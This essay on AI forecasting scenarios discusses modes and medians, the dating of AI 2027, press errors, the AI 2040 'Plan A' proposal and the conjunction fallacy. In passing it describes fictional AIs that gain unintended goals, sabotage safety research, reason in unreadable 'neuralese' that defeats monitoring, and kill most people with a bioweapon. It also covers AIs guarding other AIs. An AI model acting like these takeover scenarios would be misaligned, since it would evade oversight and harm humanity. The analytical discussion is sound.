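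*AI 2027* had to choose one outcome from such a list. In its scenario, the AIs come to value for their own sake the things that are useful for nearly any goal. Lifland recalled on AXRP that the team had given this outcome a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. Harms thought it more probable that early AGIs would have a messy mixture of desires, each related in some way to what their training rewarded. The comparison favors his answer because "a messy mixture" covers an enormous number of sets of goals.

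Technical breakthroughs raise the same problem. Suppose ten breakthroughs are possible, and each has a 1% chance of arriving in any given month. A writer who picks the most likely outcome for each one, month by month, will never include any. Considering each one over the whole two years doesn't help, because each has only a 21% chance of arriving by then. But if they are independent, there is a 91% chance of at least one, and the most likely number is two. A writer who first asks how many breakthroughs there will be can include two and then choose which.

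It would be a mistake to reject a storyline just because it depends on a particular breakthrough. In *AI 2027*, the leading company's AI switches in March 2027 from thinking in words to thinking in "neuralese", a stream of numbers that humans can't read. Harms considered this a major uncertainty, since making such training efficient would take an algorithmic breakthrough. That is a good reason to doubt the consequences specific to neuralese, such as the difficulty of monitoring what the AI thinks, but a weaker reason to doubt that research would speed up around that time, because some other breakthrough might have the same effect.

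The most likely duration of a step also depends on how outcomes are grouped. In the project above, the mode of 7.4 months comes from comparing periods with an equal number of months. A forecaster who instead asked how likely the true duration is to be within 10% of each candidate would find a most likely duration of about 12 months. The two forecasters agree about every probability, and they also agree that the median is 12 months, because half of the outcomes are below it on either scale. The mode is also difficult to define in general. Lambley and Sullivan (2022), in *An order-theoretic perspective on modes and maximum a posteriori estimation*, note that the literature contains several notions of a mode and examples of distributions that have no mode in any sense.

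A chain of most likely steps may not even be the most likely of the paths the writer distinguishes. Suppose an American company has a 60% chance of being the first to automate AI research, and a Chinese company has a 40% chance. If the American company is first, the US government is equally likely to respond in any of ten ways. If the Chinese company is first, one US response has a 90% chance. A writer who picks the most likely option at each step will choose the American company and then one of the ten responses, a path with a probability of 6%. The path with the Chinese company and the most likely US response has a probability of 36%.

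### Taking the centre of the quantities that matter

Physicists studying a box of gas would have little use for the single most likely arrangement of all its molecules, so they work with quantities that summarise the arrangement, such as pressure and temperature. The number of white pixels is a similarly useful summary of the picture. The forecast of about 4,900 is very reliable, even though no forecast of the individual pixels is any good.

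A scenario writer can begin by choosing the quantities readers care about, such as the date when AI automates AI research, the number of major breakthroughs before then, the number of extreme events, and the size of the leading company's lead. The writer estimates a distribution for each quantity, then looks for a story near the middle of all of them. A writer who has a model can do this most directly by running it many times and finding the runs that come close to the medians.

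In the invented examples above, a story made from the most likely steps takes 29 months and contains no extreme events or breakthroughs. If the steps are independent, the median duration is 57 months. Over a period that long, the median number of extreme events is two and of breakthroughs is four. A story with those features would be a much better central expectation, though its exact sequence of events would be extremely unlikely.

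The writer still has to decide which two extreme events to include. One solution is to draw them at random from a list, according to their probabilities, and tell the reader that another draw would have given different ones. Lifland suggested something similar on AXRP when he said that the group should perhaps have "sampled more crazy things". Several draws are better than one because they show which parts of the story stay the same, and because a single draw can be unrepresentative. If the chance of an extreme event is 3% each month, 48% of randomly drawn two-year stories would contain none.

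This approach works only for quantities with a natural order, such as dates and counts. Countries and AI goals have no median, so the writer has to report the probability of each option and say how the options were grouped. The writer also has to choose which quantities to report, and an economist will probably choose different ones from a military planner. The advantage over choosing the most likely steps is that readers can see the choice and argue with it.

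Medians can mislead too. Suppose a forecaster sees a 50% chance that AI research will be automated within four years and a 50% chance that a technical barrier will delay it for at least twenty. Any date between four and twenty years from now is a median, though the forecaster has ruled all of them out. Taking the median of each variable separately can also combine values that don't go together, such as a date that is plausible only if governments restrict AI and an amount of computing power that is plausible only if they don't. In such cases the writer should describe two scenarios and give the probability of each, instead of describing one scenario in the middle.

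## AI 2027: most likely year, median year and fast case

*AI 2027* is the best-known storyline about transformative AI, and its authors have described it in several ways that are not equivalent. It opens in mid-2025 with unreliable AI agents. By early 2026, AI helps the leading company, the fictional OpenBrain, make software progress 1.5 times as fast as humans could alone. Early in 2027, AI systems almost fully automate coding, and China steals the leading model. An intelligence explosion follows, in which AI systems speed up the research that improves them. In about a year they go from automating coding to superintelligence, far outdoing the best humans at every cognitive task. By then the AIs have goals that their developers did not intend, and they seem to be sabotaging AI safety research. An employee quits and leaks the warning signs to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials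 and company staff votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, development continues at full speed, robots build more robots, and in 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. A more hopeful "slowdown" ending branches off at the vote.

### Best guess, most likely year and fast scenario

On its front page, AI 2027 describes its scenario as a "best guess" about what the impact of superhuman AI might look like. It states that the scenario aims for predictive accuracy, is not a recommendation, and shows one of many possible futures. A note added on 22 November 2025 explains that 2027 was its authors' most likely year for AGI at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

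Scott Alexander's announcement of AI 2027 in Astral Codex Ten had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about 80% of possible futures would be slower. On a scale of dates from earliest to latest, the same scenario is at about the 20th percentile.

A year can be both the most likely one and a fast case if the distribution is right-skewed enough, as in Lifland's forecast for a "superhuman coder". *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, defines this as an AI that can do the coding work of AI research 30 times as fast as an AI company's best engineer. The company must also be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has research engineers. Lifland's median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2026 to beyond 2050.

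This forecast roughly matches a lognormal curve with a median of mid-2030 and a 10% chance that the superhuman coder arrives by mid-2026. The curve gives about 12% each to 2026 and 2027 and 10% to 2028, so the most likely year is a poor guide to when to expect the superhuman coder. The year 2027 is practically tied for most likely, but there is a 72% chance of arrival after 2027.

The fast-case label suits Lifland's forecast better than Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was 2028, so a story set in 2027 was only slightly fast by his estimate. Alexander was also describing the pace of events after 2027, because he and others on the team expected automation to spread more slowly than it does in the story.

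### The authors' dates at publication

In April 2025 the authors' forecasts were as follows:

| Forecaster | Milestone | Most likely year | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AGI | 2027 | 2028 |
| Lifland | Superhuman coder | Around 2027 | 2030 |
| Lifland | AGI | Around 2027 | 2031 |
| Alexander, Larsen and Dean | Intelligence explosion | Around 2027 | Late 2020s or early 2030s |

AGI here means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. "Around 2027" is deliberately imprecise. Lifland recalled on AXRP that almost everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years for AI to take over all human work, or close to the most likely year. The entry for the superhuman coder comes from the supplement's models.

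One of those models extends a trend in time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, which tests AI systems, had found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading AI in early 2025, could do 15-minute tasks 80% of the time. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. They disagreed about the horizon a superhuman coder would need on METR's tasks. Jurkovic estimated a month and a half of working time, and Lifland estimated ten years.

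They were also unsure whether the doubling time would stay constant. Each gave a 40% to 50% chance to constant doubling and about the same to accelerating growth, in which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The remaining 10% was for a slowdown. If growth accelerates, the time needed for n doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months.

Starting in March 2025, and with a working year of 2,000 hours, the required horizon is reached on these dates:

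| Required horizon | Doublings | Constant doubling time | Accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10.0 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | April 2031 | April 2028 |

The full model then adds about four months for making the coder fast and cheap enough, subtracts about one month because companies have better models than they release, and allows for AI speeding up research along the way. Even without those adjustments, the table shows that the same starting point and current rate of progress can give dates more than three and a half years apart, depending on the forecaster's judgment.

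With this kind of accelerating growth, the formula never gives more than 45 months, so the model reaches any horizon, even a billion years, by December 2028. Critics objected to this and to the fixed 10%, for which they saw little evidence. Lifland and Jurkovic argued for acceleration on the grounds that going from one-month to two-month tasks seems to take less extra skill than going from one-day to two-day tasks. They admitted that this might not carry over from people to AI.

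Lifland revised both of his models in May 2025 after feedback. The median moved from 2027 to 2029 in the time-horizon model, and from 2028 to 2030 in the second model, which starts from a benchmark of AI research tasks. In December he and Jurkovic disclosed an error in their code that had made the superhuman coder arrive about nine months too early. Lifland's own median in April was already 2030, because he allowed for the possibility that the models might be flawed or incomplete. The published medians therefore depended less on the models than readers of the charts might assume, and the May revisions brought the models closer to his own estimate.

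### How the dates moved

Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 from late 2022 until January 2025. In February 2025, two months before publication, he moved it to 2028, mainly because the second model's argument had persuaded him. Since then the two forecasters have moved their medians as follows:

| Date of forecast | Automated coder, Kokotajlo | Automated coder, Lifland | AGI, Kokotajlo | AGI, Lifland |
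|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | – | – | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | – | – | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | – | – | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In December 2025, the group's new model replaced the superhuman coder with the "automated coder". A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This is a somewhat lower bar, so dates for the two milestones aren't directly comparable. Lifland's forecast was 2030 for the superhuman coder and early 2032 for the automated coder. His timeline probably lengthened by more than the gap of about a year and a half between those dates, because the later date is for an easier milestone.

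AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had. Much of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated.

The next revision, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved the forecasts earlier instead. Both forecasters shortened their estimate of how long the time horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one. Reaching one year takes about 1.6 fewer doublings than reaching three, so at four months per doubling this change alone saves about six months. The table's April figures for AGI are the January medians minus the reported shift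 of about a year and a half.

In August 2026 the group's dates moved slightly earlier again, and the forecasts began to assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. Earlier forecasts had been unclear about this, because some of the forecasters already made that assumption while the published explanations implied the opposite. The August medians are therefore conditional on there being no deliberate slowdown, and anyone who thinks one is possible has reason to expect later dates overall. Comparing them with the April figures would mix changes in the forecasters' views with the effect of the new assumption.

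Superintelligence also needs its own dates, because a forecaster can change them without changing the date for AGI. In the AI 2027 scenario, AGI arrives in 2027 and superintelligence by early 2028. Lifland adjusted other milestones separately in January 2026. He put the automated coder about a year and a half later than the new model did and AGI about a year and a half earlier, because the model left out AI's effect on hardware research and the wider economy.

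### The press reports of January 2026

Several newspapers reporting on the new model compared the scenario's 2027 date with a later one and described the difference as a delay. AI Futures Project said that articles in the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* contained substantial errors, and it also criticised the *Washington Post*. The 2027 date was a mode, but the later date was usually the model's output with every input set to its median, which is neither a mode nor a median. That output can differ considerably from the median of many runs with varying inputs, as the sum of the medians did in the four-step project above.

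Comparing the new medians with 2027 exaggerated a real change. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of about two and a half years if 2028 means the middle of that year. Measured from the middle of 2027, the delay looks like three and a half years. The exaggeration is much larger for Lifland. His median moved by about three and a half years, from 2031 to January 2035, but January 2035 is seven and a half years after the middle of 2027. The new model's website displayed results with Lifland's inputs by default, and some newspapers presented them as Kokotajlo's view.

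The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* included the uncertainty that some other reports left out. It said 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines, but readers can't work out from those two facts alone how far the forecasts had moved.

The authors had already added the note to the front page of *AI 2027* in November. In response to the articles, they made Kokotajlo's inputs the default on the model's website and published a post listing the old and new modes and medians side by side. They conceded that they had not displayed their old medians or new modes very prominently. They also wrote to each publication. Only one replied, and according to AI Futures Project, that publication denied anything was wrong with its article.

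### The dispute over writing up the mode

Some critics found the choice of 2027 misleading. If Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, they argued, the natural setting was 2029 or 2030. A story set in 2027 shows what happens if every improvement arrives without a setback, but most readers assume that it shows events going roughly as expected. The critics also worried that once 2027 had passed without superhuman AI, people might dismiss the forecasters, and with them a warning that would be just as serious for 2030. Some also complained that the story drew authority from its supporting models even though it wasn't the median forecast of any of its authors.

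One co-author replied that the mode is a fair choice if it lies between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the writers are open about it. The end of 2027 is about the 28th percentile on the rough curve for Lifland's superhuman coder, and it was closer to the middle for Kokotajlo, so the date meets the percentile condition. Defenders of the choice also argued that people should hear about a serious danger that may come sooner than they think, even if the early date has less than a 50% chance.

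That argument gives a reason to publish an early scenario, but it applies equally well to one with "fast case" in the title. It is harder to judge how open the authors were about their medians. From the start, they stated in a footnote to the words "best guess" that their medians were somewhat later than the story's date. Lifland's median was in the supplement, and Alexander discussed the medians in his announcement. But the main text of the front page did not mention them until more than seven months after publication. Until then, a visitor who skipped the footnotes saw a title with a year in it and the words "best guess". The authors did say there that many futures were possible, but not that they thought a later date more likely than not.

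The other replies mostly explain why the date is 2027. The group began the first draft in January 2024, when 2027 was still Kokotajlo's median. They meant the scenario to represent his view because they thought giving one person the final say was better than design by committee. Lifland wrote most of that draft, although his own median for AGI at the time was 2038. By the time Kokotajlo changed his median, the text was nearly finished. Alexander wrote that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and "because it would be annoying to change".

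This history makes it unlikely that the authors picked an early year to attract attention. But it doesn't make 2027 a better forecast, because the work needed to rewrite a story doesn't make the story more likely to come true. The co-author who defended the mode granted that it would probably have been reasonable to push for a date between the authors' views. A paragraph at the top giving each author's median would have met most of the objection and taken very little work.

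### Which kind of baseline it is

The scenario's timing matched Kokotajlo's central estimate when the group started writing. By publication his estimate differed from it by about a year, and Lifland's had never matched it. The scenario is still a baseline in the sense that nearly everyone on the team considered its date the most likely one, or close to it.

The dates also partly resemble a no-new-policy baseline, because Lifland and Jurkovic said their forecast assumed no government or self-imposed slowdown, no large-scale catastrophe and no significant disruption to supply chains. But the story itself includes a lot of new policy, as the US government forms closer ties with the AI companies and China reacts, so it would be a poor baseline for measuring the effect of such policies. An organisation could reasonably use the story to test whether its plans would survive a very fast transition,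 since a planning case doesn't need a particular probability.

Extinction and survival have no median, so the outcome has to be judged separately. On the main points, including misalignment, the team tried to write what it thought most likely. When Daniel Filan, the interviewer on AXRP, described the race ending as the one the team considered more likely, Lifland did not object. Lifland said they added a second ending partly so that readers wouldn't think them more confident of the first than they were. The race ending can therefore be read as the team's most likely outcome at the level of broad categories, but there is less reason to read the manner of death that way. Lifland thought that once misaligned AIs were running everything, people would lose control one way or another, and the biological weapon was the mechanism the team chose to write down.

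Even the broad claim depends on the timing. In the story, the company has only a few months in which to slow down before China catches up, and slower progress might leave more time to make AI safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives the fast timeline a 25% chance and thinks catastrophe has a 70% chance if it happens and a 40% chance if AI arrives later. The overall chance of catastrophe is then

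0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 40% = 47.5%.

This forecaster would be right to end a story set in 2027 with a catastrophe, even while thinking the real world is slightly more likely than not to avoid one.

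## Best-case scenarios and scenarios written as recommendations

A best-case scenario is a storyline in which many favourable conditions hold together. A story with a happy ending may not be a best case, because some good results can still happen when several conditions fail. Suppose a good result depends on five independent conditions, each with a 60% chance of holding. If all five must hold, the chance of the good result is 0.6^5, or about 8%. If any three are enough, it is about 68%. A writer could illustrate either result with the same story, in which all five conditions hold, but the ending would need every condition in the first case and could survive the failure of any two in the second. Readers can test which kind of story they have by changing one condition at a time and asking whether the ending would still happen.

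### Good endings and smooth execution

A scenario can be favourable in outcome, meaning the result is good, or in execution, meaning nothing goes wrong or runs late. The race ending of *AI 2027* is favourable only in execution. Each new AI system arrives on time and no war or chip shortage delays the next one, but the AIs kill nearly everyone in 2030.

In an invented example of the opposite case, governments ignore early warnings about AI, and two attempts at an international agreement fail. The outcome is still good, but only by luck, because a long chip shortage delays superintelligence until 2045 and a small research team happens to find a way to make it safe in the meantime.

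Readers usually allow for the author's optimism when a scenario ends well, but they are less likely to do so when it ends badly, although its dates may need the same correction. *AI 2027*, for example, could be too pessimistic about the ending and too optimistic about the speed of research.

### The slowdown ending of AI 2027

In the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes to slow down. The company switches to a safer way of developing AI, and its new systems seem to be aligned, meaning that they have the goals their developers intended. The company leads China by only a few months, so it has little time to check, but the systems do turn out to be aligned. The United States and China then make a deal much like the one in the race ending, except that only China's AIs are misaligned.

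On AXRP, Filan asked whether humanity gets "luckier than it should" at several points in this ending, and Lifland agreed. The authors differed on the exact probabilities, but Lifland thought they would all agree that the people in the story had too little leeway to be confident of success. The ending therefore describes a best-case outcome while keeping the main story's fast dates.

The group tried for some time to write a version that would still end well if two or three months were not enough to solve alignment. Lifland said they struggled to produce anything realistic because a longer slowdown needed geopolitical assumptions that were very hard to justify. He considered the failed attempt a valuable result. It is some evidence that averting disaster late is difficult, but the group had set itself a hard problem, since by that point in the story China is close behind and governments have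 fewer options than if they had acted earlier.

### Scenario scrutiny

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* later proposed a similar exercise for AI policy in general. Someone with a proposal writes a detailed, plausible story in which it makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next, and whether each government or company has already done everything that serves its own interests. If the writer can't finish the story, the proposal probably has a problem.

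One example is the goal of beating China to AGI. The writer has to decide what the United States does with a lead of perhaps a year while China races to catch up, and the goal doesn't specify this. Another is a law that makes AI companies liable for harm. In *AI 2027*, the leading company has an AI that may be misaligned and a Chinese rival two months behind, and the threat of a lawsuit would hardly affect the company's decision. The group accepts that liability might still help with a different problem, such as criminal misuse. A supporter of a modest policy can write a scenario in which the problem it addresses matters, and then ask how likely that scenario is.

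The exercise also changed the group's real policy priorities. Its draft had the United States and China agree to pause before either had a superhuman coder. While writing, the group realised that a robust agreement would need verification technology, much of which did not exist. It then added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology.

AI Futures Project presents scenario scrutiny as a minimum standard, like requiring a blueprint from a builder who bids for a contract. Bayes' rule shows why passing proves little. Suppose that 30% of proposals would work, and that writers can produce a plausible success story for 95% of those and for 60% of the rest. Then

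P(works, given a plausible story) = 0.3 × 0.95 / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 40%

P(works, given no plausible story) = 0.3 × 0.05 / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 5%.

With these invented numbers, success at the exercise raises the probability from 30% to 40%, while failure cuts it to 5%. A finished story is weaker evidence when its writer is more inventive.

### What Plan A needs

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published its own plan as a scenario. *AI 2040* describes a world in which AI research would have become fully automated in 2030, but governments intervene to delay superintelligence until 2040.

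The story depends on a deal in 2029, when the US president proposes joint regulation of AI and China accepts. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that China might agree because its leaders would share the Americans' worries about social disruption and extinction, and because China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. But the deal might come too late. Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research, which the deal is meant to prevent, is the end of 2028, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview for the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. By his estimate, there is about an even chance that this would happen before a deal in 2029.

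The two governments don't trust each other, so the deal depends on verification. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultancy's guide to the scenario, describes the deal's first year. Chip makers and the owners of large data centres declare their sales and purchases, and each side sends inspectors to the other's sites. Both sides pause the training of new models but keep running existing ones. By the end of the year, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power. Alexander puts the unaccounted share at 1.5% of existing chips, and reports the group's calculation that a secret project using those chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

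Companies must also publish nearly everything about how they train AI, though what customers do with it stays private. Kokotajlo argues that this openness would improve safety research, expose dangerous practices and let other companies and countries catch up. It would also spread better algorithms, which nobody can take back. The governments in the story therefore steer progress towards bigger computers, which they can switch off. If someone published a way to train dangerous AI on ordinary hardware, inspecting large data centres would no longer be enough.

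In 2035, when AI matches top human experts in every field, the governments stop raising its capabilities. They don't yet assume these systems are aligned, so they keep them in guarded data centres, where AIs from other companies and countries watch them and report anything suspicious to people. Alexander says these measures would not contain a superintelligence.

The AIs then help to solve alignment before anyone builds superintelligence. Kokotajlo thinks a decade would probably be too short for human researchers alone. He finds it plausible that a billion human-level AI researchers, thinking a hundred times as fast as people, could do it in a few years if they were already aligned and not deceiving anyone. Meeting that condition requires solving part of the alignment problem first.

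If alignment is still unsolved in 2040, Plan A allows the pause to continue indefinitely. This gives researchers more time but requires the deal to last longer. Alexander thinks the biggest risk of going slowly is that the deal falls apart, as several arms control agreements have. If the deal had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 57% chance (0.95^11) of lasting the eleven years from 2029 to 2040 and about a 36% chance of lasting twenty.

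A collapse could also leave the world worse off than before, because countries would resume the race with far more computing power. To prevent this, the plan has each side build new data centres where its rival can easily seize them. China would build in Canada and America in Mongolia, and each owner would destroy its computers rather than let the other side take them. The group calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". This makes cheating less attractive, but the plan then also depends on the threat remaining credible for a decade.

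### A recommendation with predictions inside it

On the scenario's front page, AI Futures Project calls Plan A "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". The authors recommend carrying out the plan but don't expect that to happen. They do predict the effects shown in the story, so most of the scenario is a conditional forecast. The forecast isn't wrong if no president ever proposes the deal, but it would be if governments carried out the plan and, for example, couldn't trace most of the world's chips.

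In practice, it is hard to separate the recommendation from the predictions. Alexander says the United States "makes only good choices" while other countries follow their own interests, even when that means trying to thwart America. China's acceptance is therefore a prediction about how it would respond to an offer. But the United States has to keep choosing well for more than a decade after that. By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans have jobs, and the government supports the population with a large payment to every adult. Alexander concedes that readers may doubt the political will for such measures. The group answers that trustworthy AI advisers would help voters and politicians make better decisions. The predictions for the late 2030s thus depend on a long series of good decisions, and they are a poor guide to a world in which the United States signs the deal and then governs as usual.

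Plan A ends well, but its execution goes only partly well. AI Futures Project says that the plan succeeds "albeit imperfectly and only in the nick of time", and the story includes smuggled chips and countries that would cheat if they could. The group's blog post announcing *AI 2040* calls the plan "plausible enough to aim for", which is a much weaker claim than calling it likely.

### The odds of Plan A

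Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. The chance that governments adopt the plan and also avoid catastrophe is then between

0.05 × 0.85 ≈ 4% and 0.20 × 0.85 = 17%.

The storyline itself is less likely than that, because "something like it" includes deals struck in other years and on other terms. Given these odds, Kokotajlo can consistently say both that alignment would probably be solved if the world carried out Plan A really well and that, all things considered, "we are not going to solve these problems in time".

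Lifland compared Plan A with several alternatives in a supplement to the scenario. Hamamoto reports that five of the authors gave Plan A a 3–15% chance of happening, and that Lifland gave it a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI. Multiplying these figures gives about a 2–11% chance that Plan A happens and avoids a takeover. Lifland's 28% risk of takeover is well above Kokotajlo's 15% for catastrophe, possibly because Lifland's figure covers good and bad attempts at the plan, while Kokotajlo may have had a more successful version in mind.

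Outside forecasters were also doubtful about an agreement. In August 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 17% chance that the US and China would both join a treaty controlling or monitoring AI development by 2030, 26% by 2035 and 36% by 2040. The question, *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), covers far weaker treaties than Plan A, so a deal as strict as Plan A's should be less likely. But Kokotajlo expects constant contact between hundreds of officials more than a single grand treaty, so these forecasts aren't a firm upper limit on the chance of a deal.

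### Judging a plan against the alternatives

A low chance of adoption makes Plan A a poor forecast, but doesn't make it a bad plan. A plan is good if adopting it would lead to better results than the other available choices. Lifland's comparison assumes that the United States attempts each plan from early 2029:

| Plan | What happens | Chance of happening (five authors) | Chance of avoiding AI takeover (Lifland) | Chance of a great future (Lifland) |
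|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Verified slowdown with China | 3–15% | 72% | 42% |
| B | The US sabotages China's AI projects and uses the extra time for safety | 8–15% | 50% | 25% |
| C+ | The US slows AI through domestic regulation | 8–25% | 45% | 25% |
| C | The leading company uses some of its lead for safety | 10–20% | 40% | 20% |
| D | Companies race at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 25% | 10% |

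On these numbers, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A raises the overall chance of avoiding takeover by 0.47 percentage points. The gain is the same whether Plan A's probability starts at 3% or 15%. Lifland has little confidence in the precise figures but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than the other plans in the table.

His colleagues also think takeover is less likely under Plan A than under Plan D, but they differ on how much less. Their estimates of the chance of avoiding takeover range from 70% to 81% under Plan A, and from 10% (Kokotajlo) to 55% (Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author) under Plan D. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, an AI researcher and former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, says he thinks that building AI as fast and as easily as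 possible would lead to a takeover about half the time. Using Christiano's figure for Plan D and Lifland's for Plan A reduces the gap from 47 points to 22, which is still large.

The table leaves out Plan S, a halt to frontier AI development for at least several years. The authors say it might be better than Plan A, but they prefer Plan A, mainly because they expect a halt to break down within a decade or so, with less safety research done in the meantime. A reader who thinks a deal could last much longer, or that alignment is much harder, could accept most of their reasoning and still choose Plan S.

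The best plan also needn't account for most of the good futures. Multiplying the midpoint of each plan's probability range by Lifland's chance of avoiding takeover under that plan gives 6.5 percentage points for Plan A and 9.4 for Plan D, out of 35 for all five plans. Plan D is the worst of the five, but it is so much more likely than Plan A that it accounts for more than a quarter of the futures without a takeover, while Plan A accounts for less than a fifth. The calculation is rough because it combines one author's estimates of avoiding takeover with five authors' estimates of how likely each plan is.

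This is a good reason to prepare for the other plans too. According to thezvi's critical summary, *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander supports a global pause but doubts that it will happen. He therefore wants people to prepare for a future without a pause, and he opposes campaigns for companies and countries to stop unilaterally because he thinks they would make that future more dangerous. thezvi disagrees with much of this, but the trade-off is real, because some ways of pursuing the best plan can lower the overall chance of avoiding takeover. Suppose that a campaign raises the chance of Plan A from 5% to 10%, and that the only other possibility is Plan D. With Lifland's figures, the chance of avoiding takeover rises from about 27.4% to 29.7%. But if the campaign also drives careful people out of the AI companies, and so lowers the chance of success under Plan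 D from 25% to 22%, the overall chance falls to about 27%, slightly below the original 27.4%.

### Does a detailed story make the plan look too good?

The AI Futures Project admits that writing a scenario can make writers overestimate how likely it is, because people tend to judge easily imagined events as more probable. It also warns that writers may become more confident while still being confused about the parts they skipped.

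The authors described Plan A in far more detail than Plan D, but this does not seem to have made them think Plan A likely, since all five who published estimates considered Plan D the most likely path. The attempt to write a sturdier slowdown ending for *AI 2027* also shows that writing a scenario can make success look harder. Neither case is conclusive, because the authors did not publish estimates from before and after writing.

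The bias could still affect the 72%, which is an estimate of how well the plan works once someone attempts it. The authors spent about a year finding solutions to Plan A's problems and did not do the same for its rivals. But they also found problems in Plan A, and nobody has looked as carefully for problems in its rivals, so the comparison could be unfair in either direction. In *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work, the scenario's lead author, Larsen (2026), says that nobody has publicly worked through any rival proposal in nearly as much depth. He would like to see competing scenarios for other plans. Stories in which Plan A fails would also help, particularly if each began with the failure of a different condition.

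Most readers will never open the supplement that gives the odds. They can see from the label on the front page that Plan A isn't the authors' best guess, but they would learn much more from a probability range beside it, such as 3–15%.

### Criticisms of Plan A

Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* says the scenario reads "a bit like a fairy tale", in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed. *AI 2040*, on the German site F-NEWS, finds it useful as a warning but unconvincing as a forecast, because too many conditions must hold at once. Both are right about the odds, but the scenario's authors had already given it low odds, so the criticism applies mainly to readers who treat it as a forecast.

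Criticism of the predicted effects is more serious, because the authors do stand behind those predictions. In the story, the US economy grows by about 50% in 2032 alone. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, doubts that any realistic scenario includes such growth. According to Hamamoto, Pethokoukis also questions whether people would accept the collapse in employment. The authors say they are uncertain about the exact figures but confident that AI would transform the economy. Much slower growth would not by itself make verification or alignment harder. It would reduce the payments that help keep voters supporting the deal, although slower automation would presumably also leave more people in work.

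The scenario's politics also have gaps. A reader commenting on AI Futures Project's announcement argued that it assumes American politicians will see AI as a race to superintelligence with China by 2028, when many may never connect AI with China. The reader also thought the government might take over the AI companies, which would be popular and has legal precedents. This is a fair objection, because a government that owned the companies would have different reasons for accepting or refusing inspections and open research.

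In the scenario, the agreement with China comes before serious regulation in the United States. In August 2026, less than a month after publication, the authors wrote that it may be better to regulate American companies first and then seek an international agreement. They argued that this would slow China too, since Chinese companies learn a great deal from American models. It would also make the plan less dependent on a deal in 2029, because some of the delay could begin before China agreed.

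## Why detailed storylines seem likelier than they are

Adding a detail to a storyline can't make it more probable, yet people often find the longer story easier to believe. Psychologists call judging "A and B" to be more probable than B alone the conjunction fallacy. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports the classic experiments, some of which tested professional forecasters.

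In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would suspend relations, both in 1983. The second group gave a figure more than three times as high, although the longer story can't come true unless relations are suspended. The same thing happened with a fall in oil use and, among 245 Canadian students, with a flood:

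| Event in 1983 | Added cause | Estimate without the cause | Estimate with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of US–Soviet relations | Russian invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| 30% fall in US oil consumption | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood in North America that drowns more than 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

The figures are geometric means, which keep a few high answers from dominating the average.

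The invasion gives a reason for the break in relations. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people more naturally judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together, and that the first estimate raises the second. Suppose the chance of an invasion was 2%, and the chance of a break in relations after one was 20%. The chance of both would be 0.4%, but a reader who has just imagined the invasion is thinking about the 20%.

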